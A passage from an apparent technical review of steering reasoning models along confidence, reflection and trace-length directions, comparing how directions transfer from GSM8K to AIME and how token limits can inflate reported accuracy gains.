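| Distilled Qwen | AIME | +41.8 / −41.6 | +38.2 / −39.7 |
| Distilled Qwen | GSM8K | +52.5 / −21.8 | +39.0 / −21.2 |

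On AIME, adding the GSM8K direction had between 91 and 105% of the effect of adding AIME's own direction. Subtracting it had between 74% (in Olmo 3) and 109% (in the distilled model) of the effect of subtracting AIME's own. Each result comes from only 100 proposals, so the small differences mean little. AIME's own direction may also have had a slight advantage, because the researchers split the data by trace, with up to four traces per problem, and the same AIME problem could therefore appear both in the data used to find the direction and in the test data.

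A mismatch in difficulty does not seem to explain the remaining differences, because the same direction raised backtracking more on both sets of problems within each model. This was the AIME direction in Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, and the GSM8K direction in the distilled model. Across all five test sets combined, the strongest confidence direction also came from AIME for Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 and from GSM8K for the distilled model.

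Adding a direction had much less effect on GSM8K than on AIME, whichever dataset the direction came from. In unsteered traces, a backtracking word followed 38 to 41% of the proposals before the final one on GSM8K, compared with 67 to 78% on AIME, so there was less backtracking to remove on GSM8K.

These results are good evidence that a narrow behaviour transfers. The test covers a single token after a proposed answer. Most of these models' traces contain only one distinct answer, so "Wait" at this point usually starts a check of that answer and seldom leads to a different one. The direction therefore mainly controls whether the model goes on to verify. The test does not cover the backtracking that hard problems also require when an approach fails, long before there is an answer to propose. It does not show whether the answers stay correct either. When Cheng and colleagues steered whole traces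 towards confidence from the start, the traces became shorter, but accuracy fell somewhat on several of the harder sets.

### The commitment direction

For comparison, Cheng and colleagues computed a direction from the behaviour itself. They took the average activation at final proposals, after which the model stopped reasoning, and subtracted the average at earlier proposals, after which it continued. They call this the commitment direction.

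The commitment and confidence directions can both make the model stop, but near the layers where confidence steering worked best, the cosine between them averaged 0.028 and never exceeded 0.122. In each model, the best commitment direction shifted the probability of a backtracking word about as much as the best confidence direction did, but it barely changed stated confidence. Subtracting the commitment direction lowered the model's confidence rating by 0.3 to 0.6 points on the 0-to-9 scale, while subtracting the confidence direction lowered it by 3.3 to 5.2 points.

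The logit lens suggests why. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction promotes words such as "flawless" and "perfected", and its reverse promotes words such as "questionable" and "controversial". The commitment direction acts more directly on the next word. Adding it promotes the start of the marker that ends the reasoning, and subtracting it promotes "However" and "But".

The results are mixed, although a direction that works through particular words may seem likely to transfer well because those words are the same at every level of difficulty. Adding the GSM8K commitment direction on AIME lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 37 to 46 points, almost exactly as much as adding AIME's own direction. Subtracting it should have raised the probability, but the changes were +11.6 points in Olmo 3, −3.0 in Qwen 3 and −13.5 in the distilled model. On GSM8K itself, the changes were +11.7,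 −8.9 and +1.5 points. The direction was therefore poor at adding doubt even on the problems it came from, so the AIME result does not show a failure to transfer.

### One GSM8K trace, tested on AIME

Vitenko derived his direction differently and tested it across a similar gap in difficulty. He trained a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in text and the other turns text back into an activation. He applied it at paragraph breaks just before the reasoning model expressed doubt. The last paragraph of each description predicted what the model would write next, and he replaced it with a fixed passage predicting an ordinary next step. He then converted both versions of each description back into activations, subtracted the original from the edited one, and averaged the differences to get the steering direction.

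For his main tests, he built the direction from 35 paragraph breaks in a single AIME trace, the one with the miscalculated quadrilateral, and applied it mostly to easier problems. In a small side test, he did the reverse, building a direction from eight paragraph breaks in one GSM8K trace and trying it at 14 points in AIME problems. He had the model write a short continuation each time, and the share that began with doubt fell from 88.4% to 6.2%.

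A direction from one school problem can thus suppress immediate doubt on competition problems. Vitenko did not measure accuracy in this test, so the model may have needed some of the suppressed doubts. He also does not report how a random vector compares with the 14-point fall. In a related test he kept the strength low because even his control edits suppressed doubt at higher strengths. Some of the fall could therefore come from any strong disturbance. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because on 120 questions, mostly from GSM8K, a random direction at full strength removed only about a fifth of the doubtful paragraphs, while Vitenko's direction removed about 95%.

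The choice of source problems seems to matter little in this method. Vitenko built several directions from different numbers of traces, drawn from a pool with equal shares of GSM8K, AMC and AIME. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.93 to 0.999. When he reworded the replacement passage in five ways, the average cosine between the directions was only 0.754.

Changing a sentence in the recipe therefore altered the direction more than changing the traces did. This is useful for anyone who has only easy problems, but it makes the high cosines less informative about the model. Vitenko inserts the same passage into every description, so some of the agreement between the directions comes from that passage. Cheng and colleagues' fixed confidence question has a similar role. Neither comparison shows that models represent unprompted doubt the same way on easy and hard problems.

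### Why a high cosine does not guarantee the same effect

Two vectors with a cosine of 0.85 still differ considerably. If both have length one, the second can be written as

$$v_2 = 0.85\,v_1 + 0.53\,u$$

where $u$ also has length one and is perpendicular to $v_1$. The factor 0.53 makes the total length come out at one, because 0.85² + 0.53² ≈ 1. Suppose that the output changes in proportion to the added vector, as attribution patching assumes. The effect of $v_2$ is then 0.85 times the effect of $v_1$ plus 0.53 times the effect of $u$. If $u$ has no effect, $v_2$ is 85% as effective as $v_1$. If the effect of $u$ is equal and opposite to that of $v_1$, only 32% remains.

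A drop of about this size appears in the data from Cheng and colleagues. In Olmo 3, subtracting the confidence direction computed from GPQA-Diamond raised the probability of a backtracking word on AIME by 14.1 points, a third of the 42.3 points from AIME's own direction. They applied the GPQA direction two layers later than the AIME direction, but the GSM8K direction at that later layer still raised the probability by 31.4 points. All these directions came from one model, in which any two datasets' directions had a cosine of at least 0.85.

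The inference can also fail the other way, as Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and wanted the models to mention the cue in their chain of thought. Their main method took the difference of means between traces that mentioned the cue and traces that did not. They built vectors from GPQA, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BBH (a mixed set of reasoning tasks), then tested each vector on all three.

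Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models. When the vector was built and tested on the same dataset, steering raised the share of traces that mentioned the professor by 26 points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. A vector from another dataset generally did about as well as one built from the test dataset itself. Across the three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own vector, but at only 0.22 with its effect on the dataset it came from. The first correlation was that high partly because both measurements used the same test questions, and it was 0.75 when the researchers used separate halves of the questions.

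The cosines between the vectors did not predict this pattern. In Gemma-3 12B, the GPQA and MMLU vectors had a cosine of 0.78, while the BBH vector had a cosine of 0.15 with the GPQA vector and 0.04 with the MMLU vector. The BBH vector still increased mentions of the cue on MMLU. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the three vectors were moderately similar, with cosines between 0.33 and 0.46, yet steering had almost no effect on BBH or MMLU, even with each benchmark's own vector.

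The vectors are harder to compare because Nguyen and colleagues chose a separate layer for each one. In Gemma-3 12B, these were layer 3 for BBH, layer 10 for MMLU and layer 15 for GPQA. Later layers transform whatever is added at an earlier one, so two vectors added at different layers could have the same effect without resembling each other. But a difference in layers cannot explain every mismatch between vectors. The researchers also produced vectors by optimization, adjusting a vector until the model was likely to write a chosen text. These were almost perpendicular to the difference-of-means vectors at the same layer, with cosines between -0.04 and 0.04, and in Gemma-3 12B they worked about equally well.

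These experiments concern a different behaviour, so researchers cannot use them to predict how well backtracking directions transfer. They do show that a researcher should not trust or reject an easy-problem direction based only on its cosine with a hard-problem direction. The test set also has a large influence, so if steering has a weak effect on a hard set, the researcher should check whether a direction computed from that set works better.

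### Reading a state and steering it

Researchers can also use a direction to read a model's state without changing it. They project an activation onto the direction to get a single number, then check whether that number predicts what the model does. A direction may work for reading, steering, both or neither.

Cheng and colleagues used their best confidence directions both to read the model's state and to steer it. For reading, they projected the activations at answer proposals from all five datasets onto these directions, then computed the rank correlation between the resulting values and whether the model stopped there. The correlations were 0.49 for Olmo 3 and 0.64 for Qwen 3, whose directions came from AIME. A direction from hard problems could therefore help to read the model's state on a mixture that included easy ones. For the distilled model, whose direction came from GSM8K, the correlation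 was zero, but the same direction steered the model effectively, moving the probability of a backtracking word by 40 percentage points one way and 34 the other.

Reading works if the model's activations naturally vary along the direction as its behaviour varies. Steering works if later layers respond when someone pushes the activations that way, even if the activations seldom move that far by themselves. The distilled model's direction had some use for reading, since it correlated with the probability of a backtracking word at −0.46, but it did not show which answer would be the model's last.

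Nguyen and colleagues also found that better prediction did not mean stronger steering. They trained linear probes to predict whether a trace would mention the cue, and scored each probe by how often it ranked a trace that mentioned the cue above one that didn't, where 50% is chance. For Gemma-3 12B on GPQA, the cue with the best probe (66%) had the weakest steering effect, an increase of 1 point. Another cue had a slightly worse probe (64%) and the strongest effect, 18 points. All these probes were poor, so the finding may not apply to accurate ones. Vitenko's probes, which predicted which checks would correct an answer, were more accurate, but using one to decide when to steer did not improve his results.

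Probes can also be trained to detect correctness, which differs from confidence because a model can be sure of a wrong answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), which Cheng and colleagues cite, Anqi Zhang and others trained probes to predict, before a model finished its trace, whether its answer would be right, and used them to decide when to stop the model. If such a probe, trained on GSM8K, also recognised correct answers on AIME, this would suggest that the activations reflect correctness in a similar way at both levels. It would not show that adding the probe's direction makes a model check more carefully, let alone answer correctly more often. The direction could make the model treat a wrong answer as correct, as the "solved" direction did in the CountDown puzzle.

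Correctness probes are also hard to train on easy problems, because the model makes few mistakes on them. Cheng and colleagues had about 790 GSM8K traces per model. At 95% accuracy, only around 40 of those would end in a wrong answer. These errors may be arithmetic slips, unlike the failed strategies that are common on harder problems. The confidence direction avoids this shortage, because splitting the proposals at the median always gives two groups of equal size.

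## Why do some studies find that steering raises accuracy?

In Vitenko's tests on Qwen3-1.7B, steering with a direction that removed expressions of doubt lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points on MATH-500 and by 7 on competition problems. Other researchers steer against much the same behaviours and report that accuracy rises, in one case by 17.6 percentage points. Their steering may have improved the models' reasoning, or it may only have let the models finish more answers before running out of tokens.

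### SEAL

*SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits each reasoning trace at its paragraph breaks and sorts the pieces, called thoughts, by keyword. A thought that starts with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another approach" is a transition, which roughly corresponds to backtracking. One that starts with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "make sure" or "seems right" is a reflection, here mainly checking and doubting. Everything else is execution, the work of solving the problem.

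The direction is the average activation for execution minus the average for the other two types together:

$$S = \bar h_{\text{execution}} - \bar h_{\text{reflection or transition}}$$

Chen and colleagues take these activations at the paragraph breaks. While the model writes, they add $S$ at every break with strength $\alpha = 1$, so a positive strength here reduces reflection. They steer at layer 20 in two distilled Qwen models and at layer 55 in QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger reasoning model. The fit set is 1,000 problems from the MATH training set.

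The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with steering, under greedy decoding. LiveCodeBench is a set of 400 Python programming problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | MATH-500, levels 4 and 5 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 67.0 → 78.0 | 54.2 → 68.3 | 74.1 → 82.0 | 18.5 → 28.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 85.8 → 89.4 | 79.8 → 84.0 | 88.0 → 88.4 | 44.5 → 51.7 |
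| QwQ-32B-Preview | 90.4 → 91.0 | 86.6 → 85.5 | 95.4 → 95.7 | 62.5 → 63.5 |

Accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and the traces became 12 to 50% shorter. The one loss was on the hard subset, where the strongest model solved three fewer of the 262 problems. When the researchers reversed the contrast to weaken execution instead, the 7B model's MATH-500 score fell from 85.8% to 65.0%, so the gains do not come from just any disturbance to the model.

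These results provide little evidence about transfer from easy problems to hard ones, because the fit set already covered the range of difficulty in MATH and the two transfer tests were on easier mathematics and on code. Chen and colleagues also computed a direction from GSM8K, but they report its results only on GSM8K, where it worked about as well as the direction from MATH. They suspect that GSM8K problems are too similar to give a direction that generalizes well.

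Lowering the scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively" during generation raised the smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 9.6 points, compared with 11.0 for SEAL. A good explanation of the gains from steering should therefore also apply to this simpler method.

### Does reflection cause wrong answers?

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundant thoughts may lead the model astray. In the 1.5B model's MATH-500 traces, the average length of correct answers rose with difficulty, from 1,534 tokens to 3,323. Within the same difficulty level, wrong answers contained more thoughts than correct ones, and they attribute most of the increase to reflection and transition. Since they treat problems within a level as comparably difficult, they conclude that the extra thoughts are redundant.

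One of their traces fits this account. The 7B model reaches the correct answer, 12, several times on a fairly easy problem, but it keeps rechecking and changing approach until it falls into a loop, and its final answer is wrong.

The counts alone do not show that reflection causes errors. A model that has not found a solution has more reason to doubt its work and try something else, so failure could also cause reflection. The five difficulty levels are also coarse, so the wrong answers in each level probably come from its harder problems. Comparing several traces for the same problem removes these differences in difficulty. When Nyandwi and colleagues did this for a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, uncertainty was no longer associated with wrong answers.

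Steering a behaviour is better evidence of its effect than counting how often it occurs, because the researcher changes the behaviour and observes the result. But SEAL changes reflection and length at the same time, so the accuracy gain could come from either.

### Cleaner examples for the direction

Zhuang and colleagues kept SEAL's basic method but improved the examples used to compute the steering direction. On MATH-500, with greedy decoding and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the distilled 1.5B Qwen model scored 60.8% without steering, 73.4% with SEAL and 78.4% with their method. Prompting the model to reflect less gave 67.2%.

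Their fit set was 100 MATH training problems, and the main change was the stability filter, which keeps only the paragraphs where the model reliably reflects again. Thirty-six paragraphs passed, so as a control they also built directions from 36 chosen at random. In a test with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the random selections averaged 42.5%, within 0.1 points of SEAL, while the stable paragraphs gave 49.6%. The gain therefore came from which paragraphs they kept, not from using fewer.

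They also remove information about the question, by subtracting whatever part of an activation lies along the four directions $V$ that they computed from the bare questions:

$$h_\perp = h - V(V^\top h)$$

If each activation had two numbers and the only question direction were (1, 0), removing the part of (3, 2) along that direction would leave (0, 2). This step alone added 1.6 points to SEAL's score in the short test, while the filter alone added 7.0 and both together added 7.8.

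The finished direction also raised the accuracy of two other 1.5B models with the same architecture, without any new extraction. Nemotron-Research-Reasoning rose from 66.2% to 81.6% and DeepScaleR from 72.6% to 81.2%. The study did not test problems harder than those in MATH.

### Manifold Steering

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, used harder problems. They collected five answers to each of a set of mathematics questions from distilled DeepSeek models. They put a question in one group if all five answers ran past 16,000 tokens and were full of words such as "wait", and in another if all five stayed under 1,000 tokens and had no such words. Their "overthinking" direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

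The groups differ in more than overthinking. Questions that always take more than 16,000 tokens are probably harder than questions that always take fewer than 1,000. The activations also come from the end of a written response in the long group but from the end of the prompt, before any response, in the short group. The direction may therefore partly represent difficulty, or how far the model has got in its response.

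Huang and colleagues remove the direction from the activations instead of adding a fixed vector. With $r$ as the direction scaled to length one, the rule is

$$h' = h - \alpha\, r\,(r \cdot h)$$

at every layer and token. If $r$ is (1, 0), the activation (3, 2) becomes (0, 2) at $\alpha = 1$, which removes the component entirely. At $\alpha = 1.5$ it becomes (−1.5, 2), so a strength above 1 reverses the component.

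On MATH-500, raising the steering strength at first shortened the 7B model's traces, but the effect levelled off, and above 1.5 the traces grew almost as long as without steering. When asked which power of 4 equals 8, the model wrote a 1 followed by endless zeros. Huang and colleagues attribute this to parts of the direction that are unrelated to overthinking. They found that ten components account for over 70% of the variation in the activations, and they keep only the part of the direction that lies within a small set of such components. Zhuang and colleagues do almost the reverse and discard the leading components, though their components come from the questions alone.

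With the corrected direction, Huang and colleagues report up to 71% fewer tokens, with the same or higher accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. The traces also became shorter on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Among the studies that report gains, these are the best results for steering on hard problems. But the fit set contained many very long traces, so a method that shortens them could raise the score just by bringing more answers under the token limit.

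### How a token limit can produce a gain

Suppose a model could solve 90 of 100 problems with unlimited tokens, but the test's token limit cuts off 30 of those solutions, so the model scores 60. Steering then shortens the reasoning traces. It makes 3 of the 90 solutions wrong, but the limit now cuts off only 10 of the remaining 87, so the model scores 77. Its score has risen by 17 points even though it can solve 3 fewer problems. With a high enough limit, it would score 90 without steering and 87 with it.

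*The Coupling Tax* (2026) gives a way to split a score into these parts. If $\rho$ is the share of answers that the limit cuts off, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-\rho)\,a_{\text{finished}} + \rho\,a_{\text{cut off}}$$

where the two $a$ terms are the accuracies of finished and cut-off answers. On GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, these were 99.0% and 31.8%. The second figure is above zero because the scoring recovered answers from some unfinished traces. Part of the gap arises because easier problems are more likely to finish.

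Reporting $a_{\text{finished}}$ is useful but would not reveal the loss in the invented example. Suppose the model finishes all ten problems it cannot solve and gets them wrong. Without steering, 60 of 70 finished answers are correct, or 85.7%. With steering, 77 of 90 are, or 85.6%. The figure hardly changes because the newly finished correct answers offset the three that steering turned from correct to wrong. A longer limit, or a comparison restricted to problems that the model finishes both with and without steering, would reveal the loss.

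Token limits can change accuracy much more than steering is reported to. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), an unsteered Qwen3-4B averaged 62.4% on four reasoning benchmarks with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it averaged 31.9%, and 93.3% of its answers hit the limit.

### SEAL at different limits

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhuang and colleagues report how many answers were unfinished, and Chen and colleagues do not state their limit. The published scores still allow a rough comparison. The first four rows are for the distilled 1.5B Qwen model on MATH-500. The last is for Qwen3-1.7B on 400 other MATH test problems, with a SEAL direction that Vitenko built himself.

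| Study | Token limit | Decoding | Unsteered | SEAL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | 1,024 | greedy | 18.2% | 42.6% | +24.4 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 4,096 | greedy | 60.8% | 73.4% | +12.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | not stated | greedy | 67.0% | 78.0% | +11.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | not stated | sampled | 79.9% | 81.6% | +1.7 |
| Vitenko | 32,768 | sampled | 91.4% | 90.3% | −1.1 |

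The first two rows differ only in the token limit, and the gain from SEAL halves when the limit rises. Under greedy decoding, a model writes the same trace whatever the limit, until the limit cuts it off. The rise in the unsteered score from 18.2 to 60.8% therefore means that at least 213 of the 500 answers were unfinished at 1,024 tokens and would have been correct with more tokens. Even 4,096 tokens is a tight limit for this model, whose unsteered traces averaged 4,526 tokens in Chen and colleagues' greedy test. Chen and colleagues must therefore have used a higher limit than Zhuang and colleagues.

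The decoding method also affects accuracy. Sampling without steering raised the small model's score from 67.0% to 79.9%, which is more than SEAL achieved under greedy decoding. A plausible reason is that a greedy model may get stuck repeating itself once repetition becomes the most probable continuation, while sampling sometimes picks another token and breaks the loop.

Vitenko's test is the only one in the table with a known and generous limit, and it shows no gain. The 95% interval for the change ran from −2.4 to +0.3 points, which is consistent with a small loss or no effect. Vitenko used a different model, though, and it already solved over 90% of the problems, so it had less room to improve. On competition problems, Vitenko found that SEAL lowered the same model's accuracy by 4.3 points.

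A token limit that is high enough for one test may cut off answers on a harder one. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a limit of 32,768 tokens cut off fewer than 1% of answers on MATH-500 for each of eight models. On AIME, it cut off between 7% and 11% of the answers from the four reasoning models. Steering could therefore seem to help more on hard problems only because more unsteered answers run out of tokens there.

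The results on SEAL's hard subset fit this pattern. The 1.5B model's unsteered traces averaged 5,737 tokens on these problems, and steering raised its accuracy by 14.1 points. QwQ-32B-Preview's traces averaged about half as many, 2,793 tokens, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The larger model probably had few unfinished answers for steering to fix. It was also the stronger reasoner, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

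### What the token limit does not explain

The invented example assumes that every cut-off solution would have been correct with more tokens, but a model in a loop may never finish, whatever the limit. Steering would have produced a real gain if 20 of the 30 cut-off traces were endless loops, because the unsteered model would then solve only 70 problems with unlimited tokens, and the steered model would solve at least 77.

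*To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found many such loops in pruned models, which have had some of their weights removed to save computation. For a distilled 7B Qwen model with half its weights removed, raising the token limit on AIME 2025 from 16,384 to 65,536 reduced the share of unfinished answers from 42.5% to 12.5% but hardly changed accuracy.

Many of these models had reached the correct answer but did not stop. After 60% of the 7B model's weights were pruned, 41% of its unfinished traces on hard MATH-500 problems already contained the correct answer, usually within the first seventh of the trace. Steering that makes a model stop could raise accuracy in such cases. However, pruning makes loops more common, so the share is probably smaller in unpruned models.

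Steering can make a model finish more of its answers without raising its accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues applied SEAL to OpenThinker3-1.5B with half its weights removed, the share of finished answers on hard MATH-500 problems rose from 67 to 74%, but accuracy fell from 56.9 to 55.0%. On AIME 2025, SEAL raised both figures for a pruned 14B Qwen model. Nguyen and colleagues also computed a steering direction from the difference between continuations of the same text that finish and those that loop. Steering with it raised average accuracy over the benchmarks by 1.3 to 3.7 points in every setting they report. This direction is only weakly aligned with SEAL's, so reducing reflection and getting a model to stop are partly separate effects.

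Loops may also explain the large gain on GSM8K. A school problem rarely needs thousands of tokens, yet the unsteered 1.5B model averaged 2,015. A few traces stuck in loops could produce that average. For example, if nine in ten traces took 1,000 tokens and the tenth took 10,000, the average would be 1,900.

Loops and the token limit don't explain every result well. At 4,096 tokens, Zhuang and colleagues' direction beat SEAL by 5 points, although its traces were less than 10% shorter. With sampling, SEAL still raised the 7B model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 49.7% to 56.3%. The unsteered answers there averaged over 6,600 tokens, so steering may have produced part of the gain by letting more answers finish within the limit, but we can't tell how much without knowing the share of unfinished answers. Steering may also improve the reasoning itself, for example by keeping a model on a promising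 approach it would otherwise have dropped.

### The choice of strength

A tight limit can also lead researchers to choose too high a steering strength. Suppose a stronger setting in the invented example spoils 8 of the 90 solutions, but only 2 of the remaining 82 are cut off. The model then gets 80 answers correct, compared with 77 at the weaker setting. A researcher who tunes for accuracy would choose the stronger setting, although it damages the model's ability more. If the limit were high enough for every solution to finish, the stronger setting would score 82 and the weaker one 87.

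Zhuang and colleagues tested no steering strength above 100, so the best strength for SEAL with a limit of 1,024 tokens could be higher. At that limit, accuracy rose steadily from 19.2% at strength 1 to 25.8% at 20, 34.8% at 50 and 42.6% at 100. They scale the direction to length one, so these strengths are not comparable with Chen and colleagues' $\alpha$ of 1. They say they selected the strength on a held-out set, but they chose the threshold for the stability filter from a comparison on MATH-500, which is also their test set. This could have made their final score slightly too high.

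Chen and colleagues chose $\alpha = 1$ after comparing several steering strengths on their benchmark tasks, and do not describe a separate tuning set. They found that the setting with the least reflection was not always the most accurate, and concluded that some reflection helps.

Vitenko tuned SEAL on separate problems, nearly all from GSM8K, and chose a strength of 1.5. On the 400 MATH problems, this strength saved 18.6% of tokens, compared with 16.4% at the default. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 at the default, but the intervals for the two drops overlap widely, so this is only weak evidence that the strength chosen on easy problems was too high.

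### Fewer keywords and less reflection

The studies that report gains measure reflection mostly by counting keywords, often the same kind that defined the direction. In Zhuang and colleagues' main test, the average number of reflection keywords per trace fell from 39.1 to 10.7. The traces also shrank from 1,547 words to 1,008, so the rate per thousand words fell from about 25 to 11. That is still a large drop, but a looping trace can repeat "Wait" hundreds of times, so ending a few loops would lower the average even if the model checked its work as often as before in every other trace.

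A model can also keep checking its work without using the keywords. When Chen and colleagues penalised words such as "wait", they found that the model expressed more reflection and transition steps in other words. They report that SEAL reduced these steps too, which is one of their better arguments for steering over a word penalty. On a problem about the area of an ellipse, Vitenko banned eight English doubt words at the start of paragraphs, and the model kept checking its answer, but in Chinese. When he steered with his own direction, the doubt words disappeared, but the model still made one geometric check.

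The number of keywords is also a poor guide to how much reasoning a method removes. On Vitenko's 400 problems, the word ban removed 88.5% of the paragraphs that opened with doubt and cut token use by 24.8%. DEER, a method that stops the model once it gives a trial answer with high confidence, removed only 47.3% of those paragraphs but cut token use by 37.6%. Both methods lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 3 points.

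## Does adding reflection help on hard problems?

Most steering experiments remove reflection. In Vitenko's tests this lowered accuracy, and the loss grew with difficulty. Adding reflection may still not help on hard problems, because a model may already check its work about as often as is useful, or the checks that steering adds may be worse than its own. Earlier work gives little guidance. Venhoff and colleagues increased backtracking but did not score the answers, and when Troitskii and colleagues amplified a feature that promotes "wait", accuracy on MATH-500 fell.

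### A direction for longer reasoning

Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, were concerned with reasoning that is too short. They had three distilled DeepSeek models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, answer 1,000 problems from the GSM8K training set. Responses with traces of more than 1,000 tokens formed one group, and those with traces of fewer than 100 formed another. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in each trace, then over the traces in each group, and took the difference:

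$$v = \bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}}$$

They computed this direction at two points in every layer. A positive strength $\alpha$ should lengthen the reasoning, and a negative one should shorten it. Because they steered all the layers at once, they kept $\alpha$ between −0.08 and 0.08. When they steered a single layer, they used 1 and −1.

The direction represents trace length rather than reflection itself. A trace of fewer than 100 tokens has little room for checking, so adding the direction probably increases reflection somewhat, but it may also make the model write out more of its working. The long traces may also come from the harder GSM8K problems.

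The first test set was 200 GSM8K problems. The second was 140 problems from level 5 of MATH, the hardest level, with 20 from each of seven subject areas. The token limit was 8,192 for the first set and 16,384 for the second. When a trace reached the limit, the researchers prompted the model to answer immediately, so its answer could still be marked correct.

The direction came only from grade-school problems, but it controlled reasoning length on both sets. Shortening the reasoning lowered accuracy on both. On GSM8K, lengthening it raised accuracy by about 10% for the 8B model and also improved the 14B model, but lowered accuracy by about 10% for the 1.5B model. On level 5, Sun and colleagues found no clear gain for any model. Moderate positive steering strengths may have helped a little, but very long reasoning often reduced accuracy.

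A small gain could have gone unnoticed, because at 85% accuracy the standard error on 140 problems is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15/140}$, or about 3 percentage points.

#### How hard the second set was

Level 5 was not much harder than GSM8K for these models, though it is far harder for people. In a later experiment, Sun and colleagues ran the unsteered models ten times on the full GSM8K test and on 1,324 level-5 problems. The table gives the models' accuracy before and after a permanent change to the weights and, in the last column, the average length of the shortest fifth of the unedited traces.

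| Model | GSM8K, before → after | MATH level 5, before → after | Shortest fifth, GSM8K / level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 79.2 → 83.3% | 75.5 → 74.9% | 103 / 1,314 tokens |
| 8B | 82.3 → 89.0% | 85.5 → 85.9% | 97 / 1,127 tokens |
| 14B | 90.8 → 93.5% | 90.3 → 91.2% | 99 / 1,126 tokens |

The 8B model gained most from longer reasoning on GSM8K, yet it got more GSM8K problems wrong than level-5 problems, so the contrast between the two sets can't show that longer reasoning stops helping once a problem is too hard for the model. A more likely explanation is that many GSM8K traces were very short and left useful work undone, while even the shortest level-5 traces usually ran to hundreds of tokens. Shortness can't explain all the GSM8K errors, though, because the shortest fifth of the unedited GSM8K answers were more accurate than average.

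The weight edit fits this explanation. Sun and colleagues found the 2% of attention heads that pushed activations most strongly towards short reasoning, and removed the short-reasoning component from those heads' output weights, which changed about 0.1% of the model's parameters. The edit raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.7 to 6.7 points, but changed accuracy on level 5 problems by only −0.5 to +0.9 points.

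### Is reflection easier to suppress than to add?

Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, tested both adding and suppressing reflection and found suppression easier. They used Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma3-4B, which are ordinary language models rather than reasoning models. Each prompt contained a problem, a chain of thought with a deliberate error, and a final word or symbol that set the level of reflection, so the models were not checking their own work.

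In one problem, John has driven 180 miles from home and turns back. The flawed solution correctly works out that he covers 135 miles on the return journey, but concludes that he is still 180 miles away. The researchers distinguished three levels:

- For no reflection, the prompt ended with "Answer", "Result" or "Output". After "Answer", the model repeated 180.
- For intrinsic reflection, it ended with a neutral symbol such as "#" or "%", or with an end-of-text marker. After the marker, the model continued the calculation and reached 120, which is also wrong.
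- For triggered reflection, it ended with "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Check". After "Wait", the model subtracted 135 from 180 and gave the correct answer, 45.

On GSM8K problems with planted errors, Qwen solved 4 to 7% at the first level, 28 to 33% at the second and 36 to 47% at the third. Gemma solved 8 to 21%, 25 to 43% and 54 to 68% at the same levels. The scoring may exaggerate these differences, because Chang and colleagues counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. A response that reworks the problem contains more numbers, so it is more likely to include the right one.

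The researchers computed the steering direction by taking the average activation at the last word for one level of reflection and subtracting the average for another. They added it once, at that word in a single layer. Steering towards more reflection raised accuracy, but by less than an explicit instruction such as "Wait" did. Steering towards less reflection usually had a larger effect. The researchers also used problems that ask for the output of a Python function.

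They suggest that suppressing reflection only requires a model to stop and report its current answer, while adding reflection requires it to find and repair an error. But part of the asymmetry comes from the starting points. Qwen scored 33% after the end-of-text marker and 36% after "Wait", so a steering direction that fully reproduced the effect of "Wait" would have added only 3 points. Suppression could lower the score after "Wait" from 36% to the 4% that Qwen scored after "Answer".

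Chang and colleagues also measured reflection only by accuracy. They found that steering lowers accuracy more easily than it raises it, but this result doesn't show whether reflection itself is hard to add.

In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) steered two reasoning models, a distilled 7B Qwen model and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They computed a direction from 200 GSM8K problems by contrasting prompts that asked for detailed reasoning with prompts that asked for concise reasoning. Adding this direction in the early-to-middle layers made words such as "but" and "however" more prominent in later layers relative to "so" and "therefore". In layers still closer to the output, "Wait" and "Hmm" became more likely, and the reasoning traces grew longer. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effects.

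When the steering strength was too high, the model's output became incoherent. Du and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on medical questions and found similar results, but they did not report accuracy on either set of questions.

### Reversing a direction that removes doubt

Vitenko measured both behaviour and accuracy. He took the direction that removes expressions of doubt and subtracted it instead of adding it, still only at paragraph breaks and after the first 256 tokens. He tested Qwen3-1.7B on the 400 problems he had used for tuning, all but one of them from GSM8K. The table compares three steering strengths with an unsteered run. A doubt paragraph is one whose first sentence contains a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me verify".

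| Strength | Doubt paragraphs per trace | Increase in length | Outputs at the token limit | Change in accuracy, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 28.7 | – | 0.75% | – |
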